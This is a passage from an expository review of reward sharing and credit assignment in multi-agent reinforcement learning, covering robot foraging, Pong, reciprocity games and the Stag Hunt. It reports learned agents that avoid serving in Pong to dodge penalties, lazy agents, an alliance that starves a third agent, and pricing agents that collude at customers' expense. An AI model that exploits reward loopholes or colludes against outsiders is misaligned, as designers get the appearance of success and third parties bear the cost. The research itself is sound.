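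The local reward did not encourage any robot to stay in goal. A goalie is often the robot nearest the ball when the opponents score, but hardly ever when its own team does, so it collects penalties and almost no rewards. It can increase its own reward by leaving the goal, although this hurts the team. All four robots therefore became forwards and moved towards the ball in a bunch.

Ohta's soccer agents spread out under a similar individual reward, but his program sent only the nearest player after the ball, while all of Balch's robots could chase it at once.

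Local reward had one advantage in soccer, which was that the robots settled on a policy sooner. A designer might therefore begin with individual reward and phase in common reward, as OpenAI later did with OpenAI Five.

Balch suspected that the two tasks gave opposite results because one robot can gather objects alone, while soccer needs a team. *Emergent Specialization in Swarm Systems* (Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa, 2002) studied a task that no robot can do alone. Two to six simulated robots searched an arena for four sticks, each too long for one robot to pull out of the ground. A robot that found a stick held it and waited for help, then let go and moved on if no other robot came in time. The robots learned only how long to wait before letting go.

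Teams whose members could learn different waiting times did as well as teams that had to share one, and often better. In one run, four robots that all began with a waiting time of 210 seconds split into two groups, one with long waiting times and one with short ones. Such a split makes sense when there are no more robots than sticks, because if every robot holds on to its own stick, none is free to help.

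It made no significant difference whether a robot learned from its own successful pulls or from the whole team's. Li and colleagues attribute this to the close match between the two rewards. Each pull counted for both robots involved, so the one that arrived second to help received as much reward as the first. In a team of two, the individual and team rewards are the same by definition. Individual reward made robots alike in Balch's experiments, but it allowed specialisation here because both roles were rewarded, whereas Balch's goalie role was not.

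### When diversity pays

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, use a more precise criterion than whether a task needs a team. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One rule combines the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another combines the task scores into the team reward. Amir et al. compare the best reward a team can get when all agents must divide their effort in the same way with the best it can get when they may divide it differently.

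The next table applies this to two agents and two tasks. An agent that does not specialise can still put all its effort into one task, as long as the other agent does the same.

| Effort that counts on each task | Team reward | Best result if agents are alike | Best result if they may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger effort | The lower task score | 0.5 | 1 |
| The larger effort | The average task score | 0.5 | 1 |
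| The larger effort | The higher task score | 1 | 1 |
| The average effort | The lower task score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The smaller effort | The lower task score | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the top row, each task needs one committed agent and the team has to complete both. Two agents that each split their effort evenly get only 0.5 on each task, while two specialists get 1 on each. In the third row, completing one task is enough, so both agents can work on the same one and diversity doesn't increase the reward.

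Amir and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a task's score rises when the same total effort is distributed less equally among the agents (a Schur-convex rule), a diverse team can do better than a uniform one, unless the best uniform team would put all its effort into one task. If the score rises or stays the same when effort is distributed more equally (a Schur-concave rule), diversity brings no gain. The proof assumes agents can split their effort between tasks. If each must choose a single task, diversity can also help in the fourth row, because two identical agents would leave one task undone.

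Balch's tasks fit this pattern fairly well. In foraging, the team's result is the number of objects delivered, regardless of which robot delivers them. In soccer, a team may need only one goalie, but extra forwards cannot make up for not having one.

Amir and colleagues call agents alike if they put the same effort into the same tasks, while Balch calls them alike if they have the same policy. Amir and colleagues calculate that diversity helps in a foraging game where agents collect an item by standing on it, because agents that were alike in the first sense would all stand on the same item. Balch's robots could share one policy and still collect different objects, since they were in different places and saw different things. Similarly, in Amir and colleagues' experiments, agents that shared a single neural network learned to act differently from one another once they could observe more of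 each other, and giving each agent its own network no longer had an advantage.

They also trained agents to see whether learning would produce the predicted gains. With four agents and four tasks, the results matched the theory. The theory also predicted which rules would favour diversity in a navigation task and a game of tag, and its predictions fit the results well in a football drill where one agent had to score while the other blocked an opponent. All these agents learned from a team reward, so the experiments show when a team should specialise but do not compare individual with common reward.

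### Learning from the group total alone

Balch's largest team had eight robots. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, considered thousands of agents, such as the traffic lights of a large city. They proved that if an algorithm learns only from the group's total reward, the number of trials it needs can grow almost in proportion to the number of agents.

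Their proof uses a simple game in which *n* agents each choose, at the same time, between a right and a wrong action. Which action is right varies between agents. A right action always earns 1 and a wrong one always earns 0, but the learning algorithm receives only the average of these rewards. The agents do not affect each other and have no conflict of interest, so the only difficulty is finding out which actions are right.

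With ten agents, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answer keys, or lists of right actions. But a trial can have only 11 results, from no right actions to ten. One trial can distinguish at most 11 cases, two trials 121 and three trials 1,331, so no algorithm is guaranteed to find the key in fewer than three trials.

Bagnell and Ng ask for a little less than the full key, since a good policy may get a few agents wrong. Their argument has four steps:

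1. After *m* trials, the algorithm has seen one of at most (n + 1)^m sequences of results. If it involves no randomness, it can therefore end up with at most (n + 1)^m different policies.
2. Choose the answer key at random. Any one policy gets about half the agents right, and the probability that it gets at least 90 per cent right is at most e^(−0.32n).
3. The probability that any of the algorithm's possible policies is that good is therefore at most (n + 1)^m × e^(−0.32n).
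4. If this is below 1/4, the algorithm fails on at least one key. To avoid this, it needs enough trials to bring the product up to 1/4.

Solving for *m* gives the minimum number of trials:

m ≥ (0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1)

The logarithms are natural ones. Bagnell and Ng extend the result to algorithms that make random choices.

| Agents | Minimum number of trials |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7 |
| 400 | 21 |
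| 10,000 | 347 |
| 100,000 | about 2,800 |

Bagnell and Ng write that learning may take on the order of 100,000 days for a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day. Their formula gives a lower limit of only about 2,800 days, or seven and a half years, because it divides by a logarithm that their rough figure leaves out. A straightforward method would need more. The algorithm could try one set of actions, then switch one light at a time and see whether the average rises or falls, which takes 100,001 trials.

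If the algorithm receives each agent's own reward, a single trial is enough for any number of agents. An agent that earned 1 has found its correct action, and an agent that earned 0 should take the other action.

Randomness makes this only slightly harder. Bagnell and Ng prove that the number of trials then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of agents, because the chance of a bad estimate falls exponentially with the number of trials. Suppose that 20 trials leave each agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad estimate. Another 20 reduce this to about 1 in a million, so doubling the trials allows a thousand times as many agents at the same overall risk.

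This second result holds only if each agent directly influences a limited number of neighbours, the algorithm has access to their identities, and the agents explore enough to meet every local situation. The algorithm must then find a good joint policy from its estimates, which can take a lot of computation.

The algorithm in the proof uses the separate rewards only as information and still searches for the policy with the highest total reward, so the result is not an argument for selfish agents. A designer can keep the common goal and also record each agent's own reward where the environment provides it.

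Bagnell and Ng tested this on a noisy version of the game with up to 400 agents, where the right action earned 1 with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. They compared two algorithms that estimated the value of each agent's actions, one using every agent's reward and the other using only the total. The one using the separate rewards learned from fewer trials.

They also tried agents that learned only from local rewards. The agents looked after a ring of computers, in which a crash made the neighbouring machines more likely to crash, and each agent learned from the rewards in its own neighbourhood. These agents had no guarantee of finding the best joint policy, but they learned much faster than agents with the global reward. The number of trials they needed stayed about the same at every size tested, up to more than 100 agents, while the number needed with the global reward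 grew roughly in proportion to the size of the group.

The bound does not explain Balch's foraging result, since for eight agents it is less than one trial. His robots had other difficulties, such as rewards that came long after the actions that led to them.

### The lazy agent

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), Sunehag, Lever and colleagues described two ways learning from a team reward goes wrong, even with only two agents.

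One problem occurs when a single learning algorithm controls both agents. Suppose one agent has learned something useful and the other has not. When the second agent explores, it gets in the first one's way and the team reward falls, so the algorithm learns to keep the second agent still. Sunehag and colleagues called this the "lazy agent" problem. Their example is a soccer team rewarded for its goals. If one player has become the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves.

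The other problem occurs when each agent learns independently from the team reward. An agent then gets rewards for things its teammate did out of its sight. Sunehag and colleagues call these spurious rewards.

Researchers now use "lazy agent" more loosely. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021), for example, attributes laziness to independent learning. An agent can become lazy because its attempts lower the team reward, or because it receives the reward whether or not it tries. In either case, one agent can end up doing all the work, a problem since seen in language-model agents too.

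Sunehag and colleagues proposed value decomposition as a remedy. Each agent has its own neural network, which estimates the value of its actions from what that agent has observed. During training, the algorithm adds up the estimates, compares the sum with the team's rewards and adjusts all the networks to reduce the error:

Q(team) ≈ Q₁(what agent 1 observed, its action) + Q₂(what agent 2 observed, its action)

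The algorithm's input doesn't include which agent earned a reward. Suppose the team gets 5 points whenever agent 1 brings an object home. Agent 1's network can predict this reward because it comes when agent 1 is near home with an object. Agent 2 may be anywhere at the time, so its observations help little. Training therefore tends to assign the reward to agent 1's network. After training, each agent can choose the action its own network rates highest, which also maximises the sum of the networks' ratings.

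Sunehag and colleagues compared nine designs on seven two-player tasks, with ten training runs for each. Designs that used value decomposition did much better than independent learners or a single algorithm that chose both agents' actions without value decomposition. In a task where the agents fetched objects, each agent's value estimate rose mainly before its own pick-ups and deliveries, although the reward had always gone to the whole team.

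Even with value decomposition, one of the two agents still became lazy when they had to fetch objects through a single narrow corridor. This stopped when both agents used the same network, with a label identifying the agent it was controlling. But sharing a network caused problems in another task, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

A sum also cannot represent every team reward. For example, if the team earns 1 only when both agents push a button, agent 1's push adds 1 when agent 2 pushes and nothing when agent 2 does not. In a sum, agent 1's push must add the same amount in both cases. QMIX, a later method, replaces the sum with a more flexible combination.

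### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

Value decomposition leaves it to the learning algorithm to work out who earned what. A designer can instead give each agent a difference reward, which is the change in the group's total that the agent caused:

difference reward of agent i = total with agent i's action − total if agent i had done something else

The "something else" is usually a default action, such as standing still, while the other agents do what they did before. Suppose three robots deliver ten objects between them. Robot A delivers seven. Robot B delivers one and clears a path that A needs to deliver two of its seven. Robot C delivers two but blocks a doorway, so the others deliver four fewer in total than they otherwise would.

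| Robot | Own reward | Team reward (sum) | Total if it stood aside | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 12 | −2 |

If the robots learned from their own rewards, B would have little reason to clear the path and C would have no reason to leave the doorway. With the team reward, all three get 10 and cannot tell who helped. The difference rewards encourage B to keep helping and C to move.

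An agent's difference reward is the group's total reward minus what the total would have been without that agent. The agent's action does not affect the amount subtracted, so any change in its action that raises its difference reward raises the group's total by the same amount. In Wolpert and Tumer's terms, the reward is still "factored", and it is easier to learn from because the subtraction removes much of what the other agents contributed. They called one version of it the "wonderful life utility".

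Difference rewards do not divide up the total. In the example they add up to 8, although the robots delivered 10 objects. Difference rewards also share a weakness with Ohta's definition of direct reward: two defenders get nothing for a block that either could have made alone.

A more practical problem is that this method requires knowing what the total would have been if an agent had acted differently. A simulator can rerun the same moment with one action changed, but the real world cannot. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, compared agents that knew the reward function exactly with agents that had to learn it. Instead of the reward for a default action, they subtracted the average reward over all the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each one. They proved that subtracting this average, like subtracting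 Ben-Gal and Tong's estimate, does not change the average direction of learning.

In one of their tasks, a team had to spread out over a set of landmarks. Agents that knew the reward function learned good policies at every team size. Agents that had to learn it did just as well in teams of three, but fell behind in larger ones. In the other task, where the team had to keep a moving prey in sight, the two kinds of agent performed similarly. Both did better than COMA, which makes a similar comparison using estimates of all future reward. COMA also did worse than plain independent learners in teams of five and eight predators.

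Difference rewards work well in large groups when the designer can supply the missing information, but they do not overcome Bagnell and Ng's bound. An algorithm that has to learn the reward function from totals alone still needs as many trials as the bound requires.

In *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, Kaminka and Douchan (2025) adapted difference rewards to physical robots that cannot communicate and know little about each other. Their robots also gathered objects, but they learned how to respond when they were about to collide, whereas Balch had built this response in. In earlier work, each robot had tried to minimise the share of its time spent avoiding collisions. This individual reward sometimes made the whole swarm perform worse, because a robot could save itself time in ways that hindered the others.

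Kaminka and Douchan proved, under simplifying assumptions about gains and costs, that a swarm collects more when its robots spend less total time avoiding collisions. They then rewarded each robot according to an estimate of its own effect on that total, which takes into account what would have happened without it. A robot cannot observe this, so they approximated it from the times the robot can measure. The new reward worked well in experiments with simulated and real robots, and the swarms generally did best when their robots learned to respond to collisions differently from one another.

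This is the reverse of what Balch found about diversity in foraging, but the robots were learning different things. Balch's robots learned to choose which object to go after and where to take it, and one robot's deliveries added to another's. In a near collision, it can help if one robot pushes ahead and the other backs off, so two robots that respond the same way may do worse.

Other researchers divide the team reward itself. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes doing this for language-model agents with the Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds to each group of teammates it could have joined. The shares add up to the total, and the two defenders from the earlier example would each get half instead of nothing. But an exact calculation needs the result for every possible group, and there are eight groups for three agents and more than a million for twenty.

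*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models that process both images and text to compare agents two at a time and judge which contributed more, instead of measuring contributions directly. It combines these judgements into a score for each agent, which it uses to add to that agent's reward. Wang and colleagues argue that relative judgements are more reliable than absolute ones when the judgements are noisy or agents join and leave. They report that the method led agents to cooperate effectively in several kinds of difficult task.

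## From competition to cooperation: Pong and the forming of alliances

Balch's robots put a weight of zero or more on one another's rewards. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues raised this weight in steps from a negative value to full sharing in the video game Pong. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle.

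Each paddle had an independent learner with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces the table of values in Q-learning. The network's only input was the screen image. The learner could move the paddle up or down, keep it still, or "fire", which serves the ball. Each pair of learners trained for 12.5 million time steps.

### A single number from rivalry to sharing

Tampuu and colleagues always gave −1 to the player that let the ball past. The player that scored got a reward ρ, which they set to nine values between +1 and −1. With ρ at +1 the game is ordinary Pong, and with ρ at −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out.

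This counts as reward sharing if a player's own reward is just the penalty, −1 for missing the ball and 0 for scoring. Let *w* be the weight that each player puts on the other's penalty:

signal of the player that misses = −1 + w × 0 = −1

signal of the player that scores = 0 + w × (−1) = −w

The player who scores receives a reward of ρ, so the weight *w* equals −ρ. When ρ is +1, *w* is −1 and the players are full rivals. When ρ is 0, each player learns only from its own misses. When ρ is −1, *w* is +1 and both players learn from the sum of the two penalties, which is a team reward.

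Averaging the scores in ordinary Pong would not have the same effect, because the game is zero-sum and sharing cannot give the players a common goal. Tampuu and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the reward for scoring. The pair then loses one point whenever either player misses the ball, so their collective return depends on how they play.

### What the players learned

After training, each pair played ten games in which 1 per cent of actions were random. The table gives the averages.

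| ρ | Weight on the other's penalty | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 (rivalry) | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 0 (self-interest) | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
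| −1 | 1 (full sharing) | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

Competing players hit the ball at sharp angles, so it bounced off a wall nearly once per hit. Players that fully shared rewards hit it straight across. In their longest rallies, they kept both paddles at the top edge of the field and passed the ball horizontally. A random action can move a paddle away from the edge in only one direction, and the player moved it back at the next step. The results varied so much because not every rally reached this pattern. With full sharing, the standard deviation was 543 hits, nearly as large as the average.

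The rallies did not lengthen steadily as the agents shared more of their rewards. At a weight of 0.5, they were still shorter than those of full rivals, who also have to return the ball to win. At 0.75, they were more than sixty times as long.

In a revised version under the same title, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) offer an explanation. With any weight above 0 and below 1, both players would do best to keep the ball in play forever. But a player that expects the rally to end soon anyway can still try to score, because the scorer's penalty is smaller. Scoring rather than missing reduces a player's penalty by 1 − *w*, while two equally good players each receive an average penalty of (1 + *w*)/2 per lost ball. At a weight of 0.5, the reduction is 0.5 and the average penalty is 0.75. At 0.75, they are 0.25 and 0.875. Partial sharing therefore leaves a reason to compete, and players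 that have not yet learned to sustain a rally are the most likely to act on it.

The smaller ups and downs in the table deserve less attention because lowering ρ also changes the overall size of the rewards. In the 2017 version, the researchers rescaled the rewards to keep the learning signal equally strong for every ρ. Wall bounces were then about equally frequent for every ρ from 1 down to 0, and became rarer as ρ fell from 0 to −1. This fits the incentives, since a player should always try to score if it isn't penalized for scoring.

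### Players that avoid the game

The last column of the table shows a side effect. In Pong the player that has just scored must serve. When ρ is 0 or lower, a new rally can bring only penalties, so the players learned not to serve.

The game continued only because the players sometimes acted at random. A player that chooses randomly among four actions 1% of the time will fire by accident about once every 400 frames, which is roughly how long these players took to serve. The players with ρ at 0.25 took 276 frames, so they still served by choice at times. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that serving can be advantageous when the opponent is badly placed.

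If players are only penalized for losing the ball, never serving it earns them the same reward as an endless rally. Sharing the penalties gave the two players a common interest in not losing balls, which they could achieve by playing well or by not serving. A designer who wants long rallies could reward each hit, or have the game serve automatically.

### Random and partly hidden weights

Each pair of Pong agents trained with one fixed weight. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) drew new weights for every episode and partly hid them from the agents. Baker wanted to train agents that cooperate without letting others exploit them, and argues that agents that have only met cooperators may behave unpredictably when they meet a defector.

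At the start of each training episode, the procedure has three steps:

1. It divides the agents into groups, choosing at random among the possible group sizes. Three agents can form one group of three, a pair and a single agent, or three single agents. Agents in different groups put no weight on each other's rewards.
2. Within a group, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for the weight each agent puts on every member's reward, including its own. It then scales each agent's weights to add up to 1. An agent that draws 0.6 for itself and 0.2 for its partner ends up with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Some agents end up valuing a partner's reward above their own.
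3. It shows each agent the weights with random noise added, and tells the agent how noisy each number is. The amount of noise differs between agents, so one may know that the two share rewards while the other has little idea.

For the tests, Baker switched off reward sharing and told the agents so. Each agent again earned only its own reward, so any remaining cooperation had to come from the policies the agents had learned.

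The noise is meant to keep an agent from knowing whether another is a friend, so that it has to judge the other by its behaviour. The agent learns to cooperate with agents that cooperate and to defect against those that don't. Once some agents respond in this way, even a selfish agent has a reason to cooperate with them. Two ordinary learners rarely discover this, because both soon settle on defecting and never meet an opponent whose behaviour depends on theirs.

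### Reciprocity and reputation

Baker first used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets −2. After every round, the game ends with probability 0.1.

Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 2 and raises the other's by 4, so in a single round an agent benefits from it only if its weight on the other's reward is more than half its weight on its own. In half the training episodes, the two agents are in separate groups and share no reward. In the other half, about three in four agents have weights that meet the condition. Roughly three in eight agents overall therefore have a reason to cooperate whatever the other does. The rest have a reason to cooperate only if the other agent's response makes up for the reward they lose.

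Selfish agents learned to always defect. Agents trained with random weights learned to cooperate with each other, and did so sooner when the noise could be larger. They also defected more often against an opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

Baker then varied the procedure to find out which parts mattered. Agents learned to defect when both saw the same noisy numbers. When they saw different numbers with equal noise, they cooperated, but often even with an opponent that never cooperated. Reciprocity never appeared when agents in a group shared rewards equally and were certain of it, presumably because they did not need to watch each other's actions. Reciprocity was also much more stable when agents sometimes played against earlier versions of themselves.

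In a version with three agents, two played each round while all three watched. Baker kept one agent out until the last round, then matched it with an opponent it had watched but never played. The agent usually defected against an opponent that had always defected and cooperated with one that had always cooperated. Agents trained without noise did not learn to do this. In a harder test, agents had to distinguish between a known defector and a partner that had treated them well, and they succeeded only some of the time.

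All these experiments used weights of zero or more. Baker adds that in later trials, negative weights made reputation emerge much more reliably. This seems plausible, because telling other agents apart matters more when some of them gain from an agent's losses.

A more direct way to get reciprocity is to reward it. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) gives each agent an extra reward for reciprocating what the other did to it. In Coins, a game in which an agent can collect its own coins or take the other's, two such agents learned to leave each other's coins alone. They earned about 8 per 32 steps, compared with about 2 reported for a version of LOLA. But their reward does not come only from the game, whereas Baker's agents kept cooperating after their extra reward terms were gone.

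### Alliances and the agent left out

Baker also tested whether agents would form lasting alliances. In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses a partner or sits out the round. An agent that sits out gets 0. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. If the choice isn't mutual, the agent that made it gets −2 and the one it chose gets 1.

An agent can gain by betraying its partner. If Alice leaves her partner Bob to join Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, Alice gets 2 from the new alliance and 1 from Bob's mistake, and Bob loses 2. Selfish agents formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with random weights formed pairs that often lasted for most of the episode, and the pairs were more stable when training had divided the agents into groups than when everyone shared with everyone. Five agents can form at most two pairs, which together earn 8 per round, while the fifth agent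 gets nothing.

In Oasis, a simulated physical world, being left out is much worse. Three agents move around, eat and attack each other. Each earns 1 for every step it stays alive and loses 100 when it dies, after which it is out of play for 100 steps. There is enough food for only two.

Selfish agents died often, with deaths split about equally among the three. Agents trained with random weights died less often and earned more on average. However, at the highest noise level, a single agent accounted for up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode. Two agents had formed an alliance and mostly kept the third away from the food.

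The average covers all three agents, including the victim, so the alliance raised the collective return by the usual measure. The excluded agent may still have been worse off than among selfish agents. Its share of the deaths rose from a third to 90 per cent, so it died more often than before unless the total number of deaths fell by more than about 63 per cent. This cannot be seen from a sum of rewards, and counting only the two allies would make the result look even better.

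One response is to make the agents value fairness. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines an altruistic preference, which encourages agents to contribute to the common good, with a fairness preference, which leads them to treat each other alike.

Baker calls the Oasis results preliminary. When two agents trained as a fixed team against the third, they controlled the food more consistently and earned more, so the agents with random weights had not found the best alliance. Training was also slow, at roughly 3.8 million episodes per thousand training iterations. In two larger games about shared resources, Harvest and Cleanup, agents with random weights learned to cooperate even when they knew the weights exactly. Hiding the weights therefore seems to matter more for learning whom to trust than for learning to preserve a shared resource.

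### When customers pay for the cooperation

An alliance may harm people outside the game, such as buyers who face higher prices. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) simulated a market in which a new seller that learned with a deep Q-network faced an established pricing program with a fixed policy. When the newcomer's reward also gave weight to its rival's market share, the two very quickly reached a collusive equilibrium, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level. *An experiment on partial cross-ownership in oligopolistic markets* (Benndorf and Odenkirchen, 2021) found that human participants who held shares in each other's firms also colluded more when they met repeatedly.

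The demand formula in Grondin and colleagues' market lets us calculate how much customers would lose under full sharing. The product costs 1 to make, and customers can choose not to buy. The table shows profit and customer benefit as averages per potential customer. Customer benefit is the value of the purchase to customers minus the price they pay.

| | Each seller maximises its own profit | Both maximise their joint profit |
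|---|---|---|
| **Price** | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| **Customers who buy** | 94% | 73% |
| **Sellers' combined profit** | 0.446 | 0.675 |
| **Customer benefit** | 0.715 | 0.327 |

Sharing would raise the sellers' collective return by about half. But customers would lose 0.388, more than the 0.229 the sellers would gain, because some people who would have bought at the lower price would not buy at the higher one.

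## One agent that values its partner's reward: the Stag Hunt

In Tampuu and colleagues' Pong, both players always put the same weight on each other's penalty. But a designer may control only one of the agents, for example when the other is a person. Peysakhovich and Lerer asked whether such designers should make their agent value its partner's reward, even if they care only about the agent's own reward. They found that doing so can increase the agent's own reward in a class of games, the simplest of which is the Stag Hunt.

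### Two equilibria

In the Stag Hunt, two agents choose at the same time between hunting a stag and foraging. Foraging earns 1 whatever the partner does. Hunting earns 2 if both agents hunt. If only one agent hunts, the stag gores that agent, which loses 2 points in this example. The table lists the row agent's reward first.

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
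| **Agent forages** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

If both agents hunt, an agent that switches to foraging gets 1 instead of 2. If both forage, an agent that switches to hunting gets −2 instead of 1. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, although joint hunting is better for both agents. The only difficulty is getting both agents to start hunting, since selfish agents would then continue. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents abandon mutual cooperation even if they start there.

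Peysakhovich and Lerer first consider agents that each estimate the probability *p* that their partner will hunt. An agent takes the action with the higher expected reward, then raises or lowers *p* based on what its partner did. The expected reward is 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) for hunting and 1 for foraging, so a selfish agent hunts only if *p* is at least 0.75.

If both agents start with beliefs above 0.75, both hunt, and each becomes more confident that the other will hunt. If both start below 0.75, both forage and their beliefs fall. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting beliefs from which learning leads to it. When one agent starts above the threshold and the other below, the first hunts alone and becomes less confident, while the second sees its partner hunt and becomes more confident. The outcome then depends on which agent crosses its threshold first.

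The loss from hunting alone affects the basins of attraction even though nobody hunts alone in either equilibrium. If that loss were 10 instead of 2, an agent would need to believe its partner will hunt with a probability of about 0.92 before hunting itself.

*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) proved a related limit for selfish agents that learn by policy gradient and start with random probabilities of hunting. If the threshold is *p*\*, these agents reach joint hunting with a probability of at most 1 − *p*\*². This limit is 44 per cent in the example above. It falls to about 2 per cent when the rewards are 4 for joint hunting, 3 for foraging beside a hunter, 1 for joint foraging and −100 for hunting alone.

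### What a prosocial agent needs to believe

A prosocial agent learns from (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's. With α at 0.5, it gets these signals:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | 2 | −0.5 |
| **Agent forages** | −0.5 | 1 |

Hunting alone is now less bad for the agent, because it also values the 1 that its partner earns by foraging. The agent also counts its partner's loss from being gored, which makes foraging while the partner hunts worse than before. As a result, the agent now hunts if it believes its partner will hunt with probability above 0.375, half the previous threshold of 0.75.

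The general result covers any game with the same structure. Let *h* be the reward for joint hunting, *m* the reward when both forage, *c* the reward for foraging while the partner hunts, and *g* the reward for hunting alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer call the game a generalized Stag Hunt if h > c ≥ m > g. An agent prefers to hunt when

p × h + (1 − p) × [(1 − α)g + αc] ≥ p × [(1 − α)c + αg] + (1 − p) × m

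Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

p\* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

Since *c* is larger than *g*, the threshold falls as α rises, and the basin of joint hunting grows. This is the first part of their theorem. Joint hunting also remains an equilibrium at every α, because it gives both agents the highest reward in the game. In the example, the threshold is 0.75 × (1 − α).

### Why one prosocial agent can be enough

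A selfish agent's best response to a hunter is to hunt. So if a prosocial agent keeps hunting for long enough, its partner learns to join in, even if it values only its own reward.

To calculate the size of the effect, suppose that each starting belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that beliefs move in small, equal steps. Then, when one agent hunts alone, its confidence falls as fast as its partner's rises. The pair ends up hunting if the sum of their starting beliefs is greater than the sum of the two thresholds.

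| Pair | Sum of the thresholds | Chance of joint hunting |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 1.5 | 12.5% |
| One with α = 0.5, one selfish | 1.125 | 38% |
| Both with α = 0.5 | 0.75 | 72% |

One prosocial agent triples the chance of success here but does not guarantee it. The second part of the theorem guarantees success if either agent's α reaches (m − g)/(c − g), because that agent then hunts whatever it believes its partner will do, and its partner learns to hunt too. In the example this threshold is 1, so the agent would have to ignore its own reward completely. The threshold is lower if foraging gives an agent a higher reward when its partner hunts than when both forage. But with a loss of 2 for hunting alone, it stays above 0.75 as long as the game remains a Stag Hunt.

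The agent also gives up points while it teaches its partner to hunt. Each round of hunting alone earns it 3 points less than foraging would, and each later round of joint hunting earns it only 1 point more. It therefore needs thirty joint rounds to recover what it lost in ten rounds alone. For this reason, Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against prosociality if the partner does not adapt enough.

Agents can also enlarge the basin without sharing rewards. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) had agents take account of how their present policy would change what their partner learned. They tested a Stag Hunt from 441 starting points on an even grid. Ordinary policy gradient led to cooperation from 27.0 per cent of them, and the new method from 42.6 per cent. The gain came from anticipating the partner's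 future learning, not from anticipating the agent's own. The adjustment can also move the point where learning settles away from the game's real equilibrium, so they recommend phasing it out once the agents cooperate. Their theoretical guarantee requires this, although leaving the adjustment on made no detectable difference in the experiment.

### From pairs to networks

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested policy gradient agents, which have no explicit beliefs and learn directly how often to hunt. They kept the rewards of 2 for joint hunting and 1 for foraging, varied the loss from hunting alone, and set α to either 0 or 0.5. Each pair trained for 400 rounds, and they averaged the results of the last 50 rounds over 300 pairs. Selfish agents did badly when hunting alone brought a large loss. One prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. The gap between one and two was smaller than in the calculation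 above, so the benefit depends on the learning rule as well as the rewards.

Five agents then played on a network, each choosing one action per round and playing it against all its neighbours. On a star network, where four outer agents are connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. On a full network, where every agent is connected to every other, making one agent prosocial had little effect.

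The rewards explain why. An outer agent in the star has one neighbour, so if the centre hunts, hunting earns it 2 instead of 1. On the full network, each agent has four neighbours. If a lone hunter loses 2 and only one neighbour hunts, hunting earns an average of −1 per neighbour, while foraging earns 1. At least three neighbours must hunt for hunting to earn as much as foraging.

Prosociality failed more completely in the weakest-link game. Five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and pay 1 point per unit. Each then receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group:

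reward = A × (lowest effort) − (own effort)

The best equilibrium is for all five agents to choose effort level 5, but any level is an equilibrium if they all choose it. Peysakhovich and Lerer mixed each prosocial agent's own reward with the group's average and ran the game 100 times. Even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiplier *A* was high, they coordinated poorly.

Suppose the agents begin by choosing at random. Raising one's effort from 4 to 5 helps only if all four others have chosen 5, which happens on average once in 1,296 rounds. Otherwise, the extra unit lowers a selfish agent's reward by 1. If an agent gives equal weight to its own reward and the group's average, the extra unit lowers its weighted reward by only 0.6, but *A* would still have to be above about 780 for the increase to raise this weighted reward on average.

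### Grid games and Pong

Hunting is a single action in the games so far. Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of deep reinforcement learning agents on four games in which cooperation takes a series of moves. Three are played on a five-by-five grid, and the fourth is a modified version of the Atari game Pong.

| Game | Safe choice | Risky choice | If the partner does not go along |
|---|---|---|---|
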